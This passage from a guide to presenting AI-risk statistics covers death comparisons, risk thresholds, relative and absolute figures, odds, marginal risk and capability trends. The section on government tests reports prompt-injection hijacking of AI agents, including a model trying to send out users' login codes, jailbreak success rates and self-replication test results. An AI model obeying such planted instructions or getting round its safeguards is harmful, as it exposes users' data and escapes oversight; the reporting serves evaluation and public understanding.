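Adding up deaths also treats human extinction as equal to the same number of people dying in separate accidents. Many people think extinction would be worse, because no one would be left to recover and no later generations would be born. On that view, 600,000 deaths a year understates the risk.

The comparison correctly shows that a low probability can still mean many expected deaths when everyone is exposed. Even if the forecasters' numbers were a thousand times too high, there would still be 600 expected deaths a year, four times the aviation figure. But the college graduates' estimate of a 1 in 30 million chance of extinction caused by AI, given on the "1 in X" form, works out to fewer than four expected deaths a year, which is below the aviation figure.

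A briefing could put the estimate this way: "Forecasters gave a 2 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. Averaged over the period, that is about 600,000 deaths a year. The most likely outcome is no deaths, and the worst is that everyone dies."

### Rules for comparing risks

Advice on risk comparisons goes back to a manual for managers of chemical plants. Covello, Sandman and Slovic (1988), in *Purposes for Providing Risk Comparisons*, ranked comparisons by how likely a sceptical community was to accept them:

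1. The same risk at two times, a risk against an official standard, or two estimates of one risk.
2. Doing something against not doing it, or the same risk in another place.
3. Average risk against peak risk, or one source of a disease against all sources.
4. A risk against its cost or benefits, or against another specific cause of the same disease.
5. Unrelated risks, such as factory emissions and driving.

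Comparing the risk of an AI system with the risk of flying belongs in the last group, which the manual calls "rarely acceptable". The classic mistake is to tell residents that a factory's emissions are less dangerous than their drive to the meeting. The residents chose to drive and can control the car, but they have no such say over the factory. They may also take the comparison to mean that anyone who drives has lost the right to object.

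The manual was written for companies that wanted to reassure people, while the plane comparison is meant to alarm them. It still judges whether a risk is acceptable from its size alone, concluding that nobody should build AI because nobody would board the plane. But people do take large risks when refusing is also dangerous, as patients do when they agree to a hazardous treatment. Someone who expects AI to cure a disease that would otherwise kill them may see building it as closer to surgery than to a flight.

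Sandman (1993), in *Is This a Good Risk Comparison?*, turned the advice into questions, including whether the writer is sure of the data on both risks and whether the writer is using the comparison to settle what is acceptable. The 4,000-times claim fails the data question because only the aviation figure comes from a count. The manual's advice and the arithmetic above suggest five features to check before publishing a comparison.

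| | A flight | An estimate of AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Denominator | One passenger on one flight | Everyone alive |
| Period | Hours | Ten years, until 2100, or no end date |
| Severity | Those aboard die | Billions die, or humanity loses control of its future |
| Voluntariness | A passenger can stay at home | Most people have no say in whether a company builds the system |
| Benefit | The passenger reaches a destination | Large but uncertain, and shared unevenly |

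When AI risk and an everyday risk differ in some feature, such as their benefits, a writer can at least mention the difference. In Noetel's survey, which described the benefits, half of the Australians surveyed would refuse even a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and 20 more years of life.

### Testing the rules

Experiments have given the 1988 ranking almost no support. In *What Do We Know About Making Risk Comparisons?* (1990), Roth, Morgan and colleagues asked four varied groups of people to judge 14 comparisons written for the manual and found no correlation between those judgments and the ranking.

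Slovic, Kraus and Covello (1990), two of whom had co-written the manual, replied in *What Should We Know about Making Risk Comparisons?* They noted that Roth's team had described a calm meeting in a friendly town, and that the comparison of unrelated risks had been presented only as a way to put the risk in context. They expected the comparison to do worse with an angry audience.

They also reported their own experiment, a mock trial in which 117 people judged a company that had put asbestos in a school. All of them read that three years at the school added 0.23 deaths per million students, or 0.23 micromorts per student. Some also saw a table of other lifetime risks per million people, including 88,000 for smoking a pack a day for 20 years, 170 for a daily diet drink and 11 for regularly eating peanut butter. A defence expert told them that the asbestos was no cause for concern. A third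 group then read a critic, who argued that accepting one risk does not oblige anyone to accept a smaller one.

| Information given | People | Average risk rating (1 to 7) | Found the company guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos risk alone | 30 | 3.53 | 54% |
| With the table and the defence expert | 27 | 2.48 | 30% |
| With the critic as well | 60 | 3.53 | 52% |

The critic wiped out the whole effect, but the groups were small. When Johnson (2002) repeated the trial in *Stability and Inoculation of Risk Comparisons' Effects Under Conflict*, both the table and the critic had much weaker effects, and demographics and earlier beliefs about risk mattered more than either. People were less inclined to change their minds after hearing the critic if the defence expert had already dealt with the likely objections.

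Johnson (2003), in *Are Some Risk Comparisons More Effective Under Conflict?*, then tested the angry audience that Slovic and colleagues had suggested. More than 200 New Jersey residents judged the 14 comparisons in either a calm or a hostile scenario, and their ratings did not match the manual's ranking in either one. Over half of all ratings were favourable, and individuals differed so much that a single ranking of preferred comparisons looks unlikely.

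A drafter therefore has little reason to avoid comparing unrelated risks just because readers might resent it. But the studies of the ranking measured how acceptable people found a comparison, not how well they understood the risk afterwards, and people can be content with a comparison that misleads them. The case for matching the denominator and the period comes from arithmetic. The experiments also tested comparisons meant to reassure people about factories and asbestos, so they are weak evidence about comparisons meant to frighten.

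### Official limits as a comparison

The manual's top group included comparisons with official standards, and regulators in older industries have published limits. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives two examples. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents a safe landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a member of the public's yearly risk of death from one plant is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. The nuclear limits are equal to 100 micromorts and 1 micromort a year.

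The Queensland estimate gives very different results depending on the limit. The last row spreads the 2 per cent chance of catastrophe evenly over the 657,000 hours in 75 years.

| Comparator | What both figures measure | AI on the lower estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 150 airline deaths a year | Deaths worldwide per year | 4,000 times as high |
| British nuclear, "unacceptable" above 100 micromorts | One person's risk per year | About three quarters of the limit |
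| British nuclear, "broadly acceptable" below 1 micromort | One person's risk per year | 73 times as high |
| American aircraft limit | Chance of a catastrophe per hour | 30 times as high |

The nuclear limit in the second row covers the risk to one person from one power station, and a reactor accident does not kill a quarter of humanity, so the row does not show that AI nearly meets nuclear standards. The aircraft limit is a closer match because it concerns the chance of a disaster, but that disaster would kill only a few hundred people. A multiple of 30 would therefore make AI look much safer than it is on the forecasters' own numbers. On the AI specialists' estimates, the yearly risk per person is about 520 micromorts, five times the British upper limit.

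Koessler and colleagues proposed setting risk thresholds specifically for AI. A risk threshold is a maximum for the likelihood and severity of harm, for example that an AI system must not raise the chance of a cyberattack causing a certain amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. By contrast, a capability threshold is defined by something a model can do, such as helping a novice make a weapon. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds better in principle, because they are based on what society cares about and prevent a company from deciding what is acceptable after it has seen the result. But estimates of AI risk are so unreliable that they recommend using risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds. They also warn that a strict limit on risk would reward companies for producing low estimates.

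At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, which they could define by capabilities or by estimates of risk. Companies have mostly chosen capabilities, and Anthropic still rates its models' risk in words. California's SB 53 sets numbers for severity (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage), but for likelihood it requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material". Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* finds that governments usually set the acceptable level of risk in nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines, while AI companies mostly govern themselves.

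Numerical limits need a credible way to estimate the risk. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) propose borrowing a method from established safety engineering, in which analysts list the ways a system could cause harm and estimate how likely each one is. They criticise current AI testing for being selective and leaving its assumptions undocumented. Until such estimates exist, comparing an AI risk figure with a nuclear or aviation limit means comparing an opinion with a measured standard, and a careful writer will label each accordingly.

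### Alongside pandemics and nuclear war

The best-known comparison between AI and other dangers contains no numbers. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement signed by the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal ...".

Pandemics and nuclear war are a closer match for AI catastrophe than a flight is, because they can kill huge numbers of people and individuals cannot opt out of them. The CAIS statement on AI makes this comparison. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59 per cent of Americans agreed with the statement and 26 per cent disagreed. In Australia about eight in ten agreed, according to *Australians are concerned about AI risks*.

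Rethink Priorities then asked a new sample to explain their answers. This time 31 per cent disagreed, and 36 per cent of those who disagreed, or about 11 per cent of the whole sample, said that other problems mattered more. Some objected to the ranking itself. One wrote "It's not nuclear war bad", and another said that pandemics and resource wars were "much more realistic threats". Others thought climate change was more urgent, or saw no danger from AI yet.

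These answers do not show that the comparison reduced support, because every respondent read it. A survey could test this by randomly giving half its sample a version that ends after "global priority". Rethink Priorities adds that people may reject the ranking and still be worried about AI, so an opponent who cites the 26 per cent as unconcerned about AI would be going beyond the evidence.

"Alongside" is also ambiguous. It may mean that AI is as dangerous as nuclear war, that it belongs in the same broad class, or only that governments should work on both. The signatories ranked priorities and gave no probability, so "experts say AI is as dangerous as nuclear war" is a misquotation. Anyone who borrows the sentence for a bill or briefing should state which meaning they intend, for example that AI deserves a standing budget and an emergency plan, as pandemics have.

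## Reporting a difference or an increase

Many figures in AI policy describe a change, such as how much more dangerous a new model is than the last one. A writer can give the change as a relative difference, which is a ratio or a percentage of the baseline, or as an absolute difference, which is in the quantity's own units. Cochrane's *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information*, a review of medical research, illustrates both with a drug for brittle bones. Over three years, 10 per cent of untreated people break a hip, compared with 5 per cent of those who take the drug. The drug cuts the risk by 50 per cent in relative terms and by 5 percentage points in absolute terms.

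A reader can work out both the absolute and the relative difference from the two rates, but cannot work out the rates from "50 per cent" alone, because a fall from 2 in a million to 1 in a million is also a 50 per cent cut. Quoting only the ratio therefore removes information, unlike converting hours to days.

### What relative figures do to readers

Cochrane reviewers pooled 35 studies of how people respond to different ways of presenting risk. People who read the relative reduction instead of the absolute one thought a treatment did more and were more willing to adopt it, but they understood the information no better. The standardised effect on persuasion was 0.66, so a reader of the relative figure would be more persuaded than a reader of the absolute figure about 68 per cent of the time. The effects were similar for health professionals and other readers.

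Some individual studies found bigger gaps. *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks* (Farmer, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) cites one in which 57 per cent of patients would choose a medicine when it was described in relative terms, but only 15 per cent when it was described in absolute terms. In another, 94 per cent of doctors judged a drug effective when they read a relative fall in deaths, and 68 per cent when they read the same fall as 2 percentage points.

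Wording about gains and losses can exaggerate the apparent effect of using relative instead of absolute figures. In *Presenting the improved possibility for staying well might be better*, 68 per cent of family doctors would take a drug to "reduce" their risk of cardiovascular death by 50 per cent. Only 18 per cent would take it to raise their chance of avoiding such a death from 98 to 99 per cent. The drug's effect is the same, but the second version both gives absolute rates and describes survival instead of death, so the 50-point gap can't be put down to relative figures alone.

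Farmer and colleagues also tested what readers assume when a news story leaves the rates out. In March 2019 the BBC published a story linking mushrooms to a lower risk of mild cognitive impairment. Some readers saw a version saying that eating mushrooms cut the risk by 50 per cent, and others saw one saying that it cut the risk from 19 in 100 people to 9 in 100. The team then asked 189 readers of the first version to guess the two rates. Their median guesses of 17 and 9 were close, but 97 per cent of these readers got the rates wrong, and the typical reader missed the higher one by 11 percentage points.

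The errors cancelled out across the group, but a legislator reading alone doesn't get that benefit. Farmer and colleagues also doubt that a crowd would do as well with an obscure risk of 1 in 10,000. Most people have some idea how common memory problems are, but hardly anyone knows how often attackers manage to hijack an AI agent.

Absolute numbers don't guarantee understanding either. In *Randomized trial of dentists' understanding* (Nadanovsky, Oliveira and colleagues, 2024), 101 dentists in Rio de Janeiro read about a gum treatment. Without it, 4 in 100 patients would lose several teeth, and the treatment would prevent one or two of those cases. Among dentists who read the benefit as a percentage reduction, 69 per cent thought at least 20 patients in 100 would benefit. Among those who read absolute numbers, 45 per cent made the same mistake, often because they counted every patient who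 kept their teeth as a treatment success. The dentists with absolute numbers also rated the treatment as more effective, the opposite of what Cochrane's review would lead one to expect.

None of the studies in the Cochrane review involved policymakers or measured what people went on to do. Most concern reductions in risk, while AI policy mostly deals with increases. The experiments are a good reason to report both rates, but they don't show how much a multiple reported alone will mislead a legislative committee.

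### Five times as likely, or eight points more

A forecast about AI and catastrophe contains both kinds of difference. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked the experts on its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel how likely AI was to cause a global catastrophe, defined as an event that kills more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. They answered for a world in which AI progress to 2030 is slow and AI is only a capable assistant, and for one in which progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans. The rates below come from the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

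| Median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Relative difference | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 times | 0.92 points |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 times | 4 points |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 times | 8 points |

The institute's headline of "a roughly 5x increase" fits 2050 and 2100. The row for 2030 has the largest ratio but the smallest gap in percentage points, so an advocate of urgent regulation could accurately quote "twelve times as likely by 2030", while an opponent could just as accurately quote "less than one percentage point".

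The twelvefold figure is also the least stable in the table, because its denominator is a guess at a very small number. If the median expert had answered 0.05 per cent for the slow world, the ratio would be 20, and if the answer had been 0.2 per cent, it would be 5. The gap would be 0.95 percentage points in the first case and 0.8 in the second.

"Five times as high" is also clearer than "a 5x increase", which has two possible meanings. A rise from 2 to 10 per cent makes the risk five times as high, but it is an increase of 400 per cent, so a pedantic reader could take a 5x increase from 2 per cent to end at 12 per cent.

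Anyone weighing a policy needs the absolute difference. Suppose a law would cut the chance of rapid progress from 40 to 30 per cent and make slow progress 10 points more likely. Multiplying the shift by the gap gives its effect on the chance of catastrophe:

- By 2100: 10% × 8 points = 0.8 points, or 8 in 1,000.
- By 2030: 10% × 0.92 points = 0.09 points, or about 1 in 1,000.

Neither number can be calculated from the ratio of five alone. The calculation assumes that slowing AI down would turn the experts' rapid world into their slow one. But the two worlds may differ in more than the speed of AI, so the gap between their forecast risks is not necessarily the amount a law could remove. Absolute figures are also the only kind that can be compared with a tolerable-risk limit, such as the one for nuclear plants.

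The ratio is more useful when people disagree about the baseline. A sceptic who thinks the experts' figures are ten times too high might still accept that rapid progress makes a catastrophe five times as likely, and would then put the two risks at 0.2 and 1 per cent. But someone who puts the risk under slow progress at 30 per cent cannot use the same ratio, because five times that risk would be 150 per cent.

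The institute expressed the change in a third way, as AI's share of all catastrophic risk this century. The median expert put that share at about 30 per cent in the slow world and 67 per cent in the rapid one. The share a little more than doubles while the risk from AI grows fivefold, because the total also includes the risk from AI.

### Multiples in government tests

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests AI models, reported both complete and incomplete comparisons in its September 2025 evaluation of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In an incomplete comparison, CAISI found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were "12 times more likely" than leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted to derail them. In a complete one, it found that the same model answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious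 requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting past a model's refusals, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

The second comparison is also a ratio of about 12, but because CAISI gave the rates, readers can see that the gap is 86 points. The rates behind the hijacking ratio could be 12 per cent against 1 or 96 per cent against 8, though the American rate can't be above 8.3 per cent because DeepSeek's can't exceed 100. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reports rates for one of the hijacking tests. DeepSeek's R1 tried to send out users' login codes in 37 per cent of cases and American models did so in 4 per cent, a ratio of about 9 and a gap of 33 points.

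Ratios also change when the writer counts the opposite outcome. DeepSeek's model resisted 6 per cent of the jailbroken requests and the American models resisted 92 per cent, so the American models were about 15 times as likely to resist. The difference is 86 percentage points whichever outcome the writer counts.

Other lines in CAISI's release need a rate or a clearer unit:

- DeepSeek's models repeated "four times as many" misleading Chinese government narratives. Ticong gives 12 per cent of answers in Chinese and 5 per cent in English for one model, against 2 to 3 per cent for American ones. In English the gap is only 2 or 3 points.
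- The best American model solved "over 20% more tasks" in software and cybersecurity. That could mean 20 per cent more or 20 percentage points more. On one cybersecurity test Ticong reports 74 per cent against 40, which is a gap of 34 points and also 85 per cent more tasks.
- Downloads of DeepSeek's models rose "nearly 1,000%". That makes them almost eleven times as high as before, from a starting figure that the release leaves out.

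Apart from the download figure, these comparisons use American models as the baseline. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), on another Chinese model, uses two baselines. It reports in one sentence that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models and much more often than American ones. Quoting only one of these comparisons would make the model look either careful or reckless.

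The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes AI systems as up to 90 per cent better than human experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Experts scored 44 per cent on that test, so the best systems scored a little over 80 per cent. The difficulty of the test limits how large such a figure can be. A perfect score is 127 per cent better than an expert score of 44, but only 25 per cent better than an expert score of 80.

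UK AISI also reports a "40x difference" in the effort that its experts needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. The first took 10 minutes and the second over 7 hours. The ratio is a fair measure of how much the safeguards improved, but the absolute time matters more for judging whether they would stop a determined attacker. The second model took about one working day for an expert, though UK AISI expects a novice to need far longer.

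Elsewhere UK AISI reports the success rates themselves. Success on its tests of self-replication, the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet, rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025. These figures cover 11 of the 20 tests in the set, so they are not success rates for the whole set.

### Odds and probabilities

A multiple may refer to odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A 10 per cent chance is odds of 10 to 90, or 0.11. UK AISI found that people without a scientific background had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for a virology experiment if they used AI as well as the internet. *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, an article on the news site Transformer, turned this into "almost five times more likely".

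"4.7 times the odds" and "4.7 times as likely" are close only when success is rare. If 10 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, their odds would be 0.11. Multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of 0.52, which convert back to a success rate of 0.52 ÷ 1.52, or 34 per cent, which is 3.4 times as high. UK AISI gave no success rates with the 4.7 figure, so the first column here is hypothetical.

| Success with the internet alone | Success at 4.7 times the odds | Times as likely | Gap |
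|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9% | 4.4 | 7 points |
| 10% | 34% | 3.4 | 24 points |
| 50% | 82% | 1.6 | 32 points |

Odds are useful to statisticians because a ratio of odds can apply to any baseline without pushing a probability above 100 per cent. CAISI's charts of model ability also use odds, with 400 points standing for ten times the odds of solving a task. A 400-point gain would raise a model's success rate from 1 to 9 per cent on a hard task and from 50 to 91 per cent on an easier one. A briefing for non-statisticians should give the success rates before and after instead.

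### Test questions and finished laboratory work

Two studies from early 2026 measured how much AI helps novices with biology, and their headline results look contradictory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult questions and computer-based problems, allowing up to 13 hours for some. Novices with access to AI models were "4.16 times more accurate" than novices with only the internet. The 4.16 is a ratio of odds. Accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent, an increase of 12 percentage points, or roughly three and a half times the original rate.

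Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, put 153 novices in a real laboratory for eight weeks. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) finished the core sequence of three tasks.

The people with AI were 21 per cent less likely to finish, but this relative figure should not be used in a headline because it comes from a difference of one person. With two more finishers, the AI group would have been 18 per cent more likely to finish. Hong and colleagues' statistical range runs from about a quarter as likely to 2.6 times as likely, so the trial rules out only a very large effect on finishing.

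The choice of end point matters as much as the choice of ratio or gap. The laboratory trial looks different if one counts steps instead of finished sequences, because a larger share of the AI group than of the others succeeded on 21 of the 22 steps monitored. On the most often completed of the advanced tasks, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the others. Pooling all the tasks, the team estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

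The two results can both be correct. Answering a question takes knowledge, which an AI model can supply in seconds, but laboratory work also takes practical skill and weeks without a serious mistake. The fourfold gain was in test answers, so it does not measure the increase in danger from novices. The laboratory result does not prove that AI adds nothing, because so few people finished in either group. Both teams also used models from 2025, so neither result measures how much today's much stronger models can help.

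### Marginal risk

Both studies estimate marginal risk, the risk AI adds beyond what people could do without it. The estimate depends on which baseline counts as "without it". Suppose 20 in 100 novices can complete a dangerous task with a new model. These invented numbers show how much the model adds under three baselines.

| Baseline | Success without the new model | Added by the new model | Times as likely |
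|---|---|---|---|
| No tools at all | 1 in 100 | 19 points | 20 |
| The internet without AI | 8 in 100 | 12 points | 2.5 |
| Last year's AI models | 17 in 100 | 3 points | 1.2 |

People dispute which row is right, and different rows suit different sides. A company about to release the model will prefer the last row. It can reasonably argue that if last year's models stay available, holding back the new one would prevent only the extra 3 points. The objection is that the same argument can be made for every release. Five releases that add 3 points each add 15 in total, and the baseline rises only because companies released the earlier models.

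The comparison in the first row attributes to AI what libraries and search engines already made possible, so few people would defend it as a measure of AI's contribution. The internet baseline, which the two biology teams used, avoids both problems, but it is becoming artificial because search engines now include AI answers. Zhang and colleagues had to steer their comparison group away from Google's AI summaries, and Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on participants' computers and on the network. Even so, 4 of the 76 people in the internet group reported some use of AI for the study.

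Marginal risk also depends on who uses the tool. Zhang and colleagues found that novices with AI beat experts with only internet access on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. The AI models alone often beat the novices using them. A study of novices may therefore understate what a skilled user could get from the same model.

The sensible baseline is whatever would be available if the decision went the other way. For an official deciding whether one company may release one model, that includes other models already on the market. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, belong in that baseline permanently because nobody can recall them. For a legislature deciding whether to regulate the whole industry, the internet without AI is a better comparison, because last year's models are part of what it would regulate. A risk report can serve both readers by giving the increase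 since the last model and the total increase since a fixed date.

### Counts that need a denominator

The number of reported AI incidents can rise even if the number of incidents doesn't. Suppose 200 serious incidents happen each year. If developers report a quarter of them in the first year and half in the second, the official count rises from 50 to 100, and a newspaper could truthfully write that reports doubled. New York's reporting rules start in January 2027, so its count will rise from zero because the state has begun to count. Companies with the best monitoring may also report the most. An incident office could publish the number of reporting developers and a rough measure of how much people use their models.

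Figures for cybercrime have a similar weakness, because both the recorded and the forecast totals cover only losses that victims report to the FBI. The Forecasting Research Institute quotes nearly $21 billion in reported losses for 2025, about double the $10.3 billion of 2022. Its experts expect $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid, which is $24 billion, or 52 per cent, more. The totals would also rise if victims reported more of their losses, even if crime did not increase.

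Some rates have a denominator that readers are unlikely to guess. In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra a "hallucination rate" of 59 per cent on a test of factual knowledge. Many readers will think that 59 per cent of its answers were false. The firm in fact divides wrong answers by all the questions that the model did not get right, including those it declined to answer or got partly right. If the model answered 60 questions in 100 correctly, which is an assumption, the rate covers the other 40:

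40 × 59% ≈ 24 wrong answers in every 100 questions

On 100 questions, the same hallucination rate would mean 12 wrong answers for a model that gets 80 right, and 35 for a model that gets 40 right. A model can even have a higher rate and make fewer errors. One that gets 90 questions right and guesses wrongly on 9 of the other 10 has a rate of 90 per cent. One that gets 40 right and guesses wrongly on 15 of the other 60 has a rate of 25 per cent but makes more errors.

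Specialists misread this denominator too. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* defines the rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, then gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview 54 per cent accuracy and an 88 per cent hallucination rate. Correct and incorrect answers cannot add up to 142 per cent of the total. The firm's own definition counts only the questions the model did not answer correctly, so the model was wrong on 88 per cent of the other 46 in every 100, or about 40. The article's overall score for the model is consistent with this. The test subtracts wrong answers from right ones, and 54 minus 40 is 14, close to the reported 13.

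OpenAI's published hallucination rates come from a different test, so they can't be compared with the 59 per cent, but they show how a small correction can change a relative claim. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that the company's launch page in September first gave an earlier Astra model a rate of 4.2 per cent, compared with 12.2 per cent for its predecessor. Hours later the figures had changed to 2 and 9.4 per cent. The absolute improvement shrank from 8 percentage points to 7.4, while the relative reduction grew from 66 to 79 per cent.

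A constant percentage can hide a growing number. Suppose AI tools make software vulnerabilities easier to find, and the number recorded in a year doubles from 50,000 to 100,000, while the share that attackers exploit stays at 1.4 per cent. The unchanged share may reassure readers even though the number of exploited vulnerabilities has doubled from 700 to 1,400.

The doubling in recorded flaws would be weaker evidence of danger than the doubling in exploited ones. AI tools can find flaws that programmers wrote years ago, and each flaw that its maker then fixes is one fewer for attackers to use. The number of exploited flaws is closer to actual harm, and is also a better guide for a security team estimating how many urgent repairs to expect.

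Very small baselines make increases look huge. Suppose campaigns spend $60,000 on promoting AI-made ads at one national election and $180 million at the next. Spending is then 3,000 times as high, largely because $60,000 is a tiny sum for a national election. If spending doubled at the election after that, it would grow by another $180 million, about as much as it did in the 3,000-fold rise.

The total can also mislead, because few readers know whether $180 million is a lot for a national election. Farmer and colleagues make a similar point about unemployment, where "18,000 more people" may sound more alarming than a rise of 0.1 per cent. The share of all campaign advertising spending that went to AI-made ads would help a legislator more than the multiple or the total. Without that share, a briefing could say: "Campaigns spent $180 million promoting AI-made ads at this election, up from $60,000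 at the last one."

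## Describing the speed of progress and the length of a delay

A writer describing speed has to choose a period of time as well as a unit. The best-known measure of how fast AI is progressing comes from the evaluator METR, which tracks the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. In January 2026 METR published doubling times of 196, 131 and 89 days for this length, which differ because each trend starts in a different year.

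### What a time horizon measures

Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure, which they call the time horizon. It is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* sets out the method:

1. METR assembles a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering and machine learning. The January 2026 set has 228.
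2. Skilled people do the tasks, and METR records how long they take.
3. Each AI model tries each task about eight times.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 50 per cent.

Human working time measures how hard a task is, not how long the AI spends on it. A model with a 12-hour horizon may finish a 12-hour task in minutes, and the figure does not mean that it can work unsupervised for half a day. The unit puts a quick bug fix and a week of research on one scale, and it has no upper limit, whereas a test score cannot exceed 100 per cent. But it is easy to convert wrongly, because the hours are working hours. Twelve hours is a day and a half of work, and 270 hours is almost seven 40-hour weeks, not 11 days.

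The success rate matters as much as the length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives horizons at both 50 and 80 per cent. The fitted curve has this form, where t is the human time, h is the 50 per cent horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

In early 2026 the longest 50 per cent horizon was about 12 hours, and in April the longest 80 per cent horizon was 1.5 hours. A curve through both points has b = 2/3 and gives the following lengths.

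| Success rate | Length of task |
|---|---|
| 99% | 44 seconds |
| 90% | 27 minutes |
| 80% | 1.5 hours |
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 20% | 96 hours |

The top and bottom rows extrapolate the curve far beyond what the tests can support, but the pattern holds: the more reliable the model has to be, the shorter the tasks it can do. "AI can do 12-hour tasks" and "AI is 90 per cent reliable only on tasks under half an hour" could describe the same model. An employer who can't check the work needs one of the upper rows. Even the bottom row may be relevant to someone worried about an attacker who can try repeatedly.

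### One trend in several forms

Call the doubling time D, in days. Three formulas convert it into the other common forms:

- Yearly multiple = 2^(365 ÷ D)
- Orders of magnitude a year = 0.301 × 365 ÷ D
- Days to grow tenfold = 3.32 × D

METR (2026) supplied the doubling times in this table, and the formulas give the rest.

| Trend starts in | Doubling time | Yearly multiple | Orders of magnitude a year | Time to grow tenfold |
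|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 | 0.56 | 21 months |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 | 0.84 | 14 months |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 | 1.23 | 10 months |

The figures within a row are equivalent, but some look more dramatic than others. The bottom doubling time is a little under half the top one, which sounds like a doubling of speed, but the bottom yearly multiple is nearly five times the top one. Cutting a doubling time by a fixed number of days also raises the yearly multiple more when the doubling time is already short. Going from 196 to 131 days raises the multiple by about 3, while going from 131 to 89 days, a smaller cut, raises it by about 10.

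A revision by METR shows how the choice of measure changes the size of a reported speed-up. When METR changed its tasks in January, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, which METR described as progress being 20 per cent more rapid. The doubling time is about 20 per cent shorter, but doublings come 26 per cent more often, and the yearly multiple rises by about 50 per cent, from 4.6 to 6.9. Part of the change came from the baseline, since the new tasks lowered the scores of two early versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent, and a lower starting point makes the measured growth faster.

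The same model looks more months ahead of trend when it is compared with a slower trend. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra, who now works at METR, gives a time horizon of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. If horizons double every 131 days, Opus 4.6 should have reached 7.5 hours, so it was about three months ahead. If they double every 196 days, it should have reached 6.5 hours, so it was almost six months ahead. METR's statistical range for Opus 4.6 is 5.3 to 66 hours, which would put it anywhere from two months behind the faster trend to more than a year ahead of it.

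### Why growth surprises people

People tend to underestimate exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor in each period. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), Wagenaar and Sagaria asked people to extend exponential series, and 90 per cent gave answers below half the correct value. In 2020 Lammers, Crusius and Gast found that Americans thought coronavirus cases were growing by roughly constant amounts. Explaining the mistake improved their estimates and raised their support for social distancing.

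With a doubling time of 131 days, a time horizon grows about 48-fold in two years. A reader who expects the second year to add the same amount as the first would predict only 13-fold growth. Giving the starting value and the value expected at a particular date, such as "from 5 hours to about 35 hours in a year", spares readers the extrapolation.

Forecasters who know the subject have also guessed low. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports median predictions of 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 from superforecasters for the longest 80 per cent horizon at the end of 2026. When the survey began on 20 April, the longest was 1.5 hours. If the 80 per cent horizon grew as fast as the 50 per cent one, it would reach 3.7 hours by the end of the year on the slowest trend in the table, and 5.8 on the 131-day trend. On 8 May METR estimated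 the 80 per cent horizon of a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours 6 minutes.

Exponential growth bias may not explain the low forecasts. A forecaster could sensibly have expected progress to slow, or METR to run out of suitable tasks. Cotra explicitly extrapolated the long-run trend, added a margin for faster recent growth, and in January still forecast a 50 per cent horizon of only 24 hours for the end of 2026. By early March, Cotra thought that forecast was much too conservative.

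### Linear and logarithmic charts

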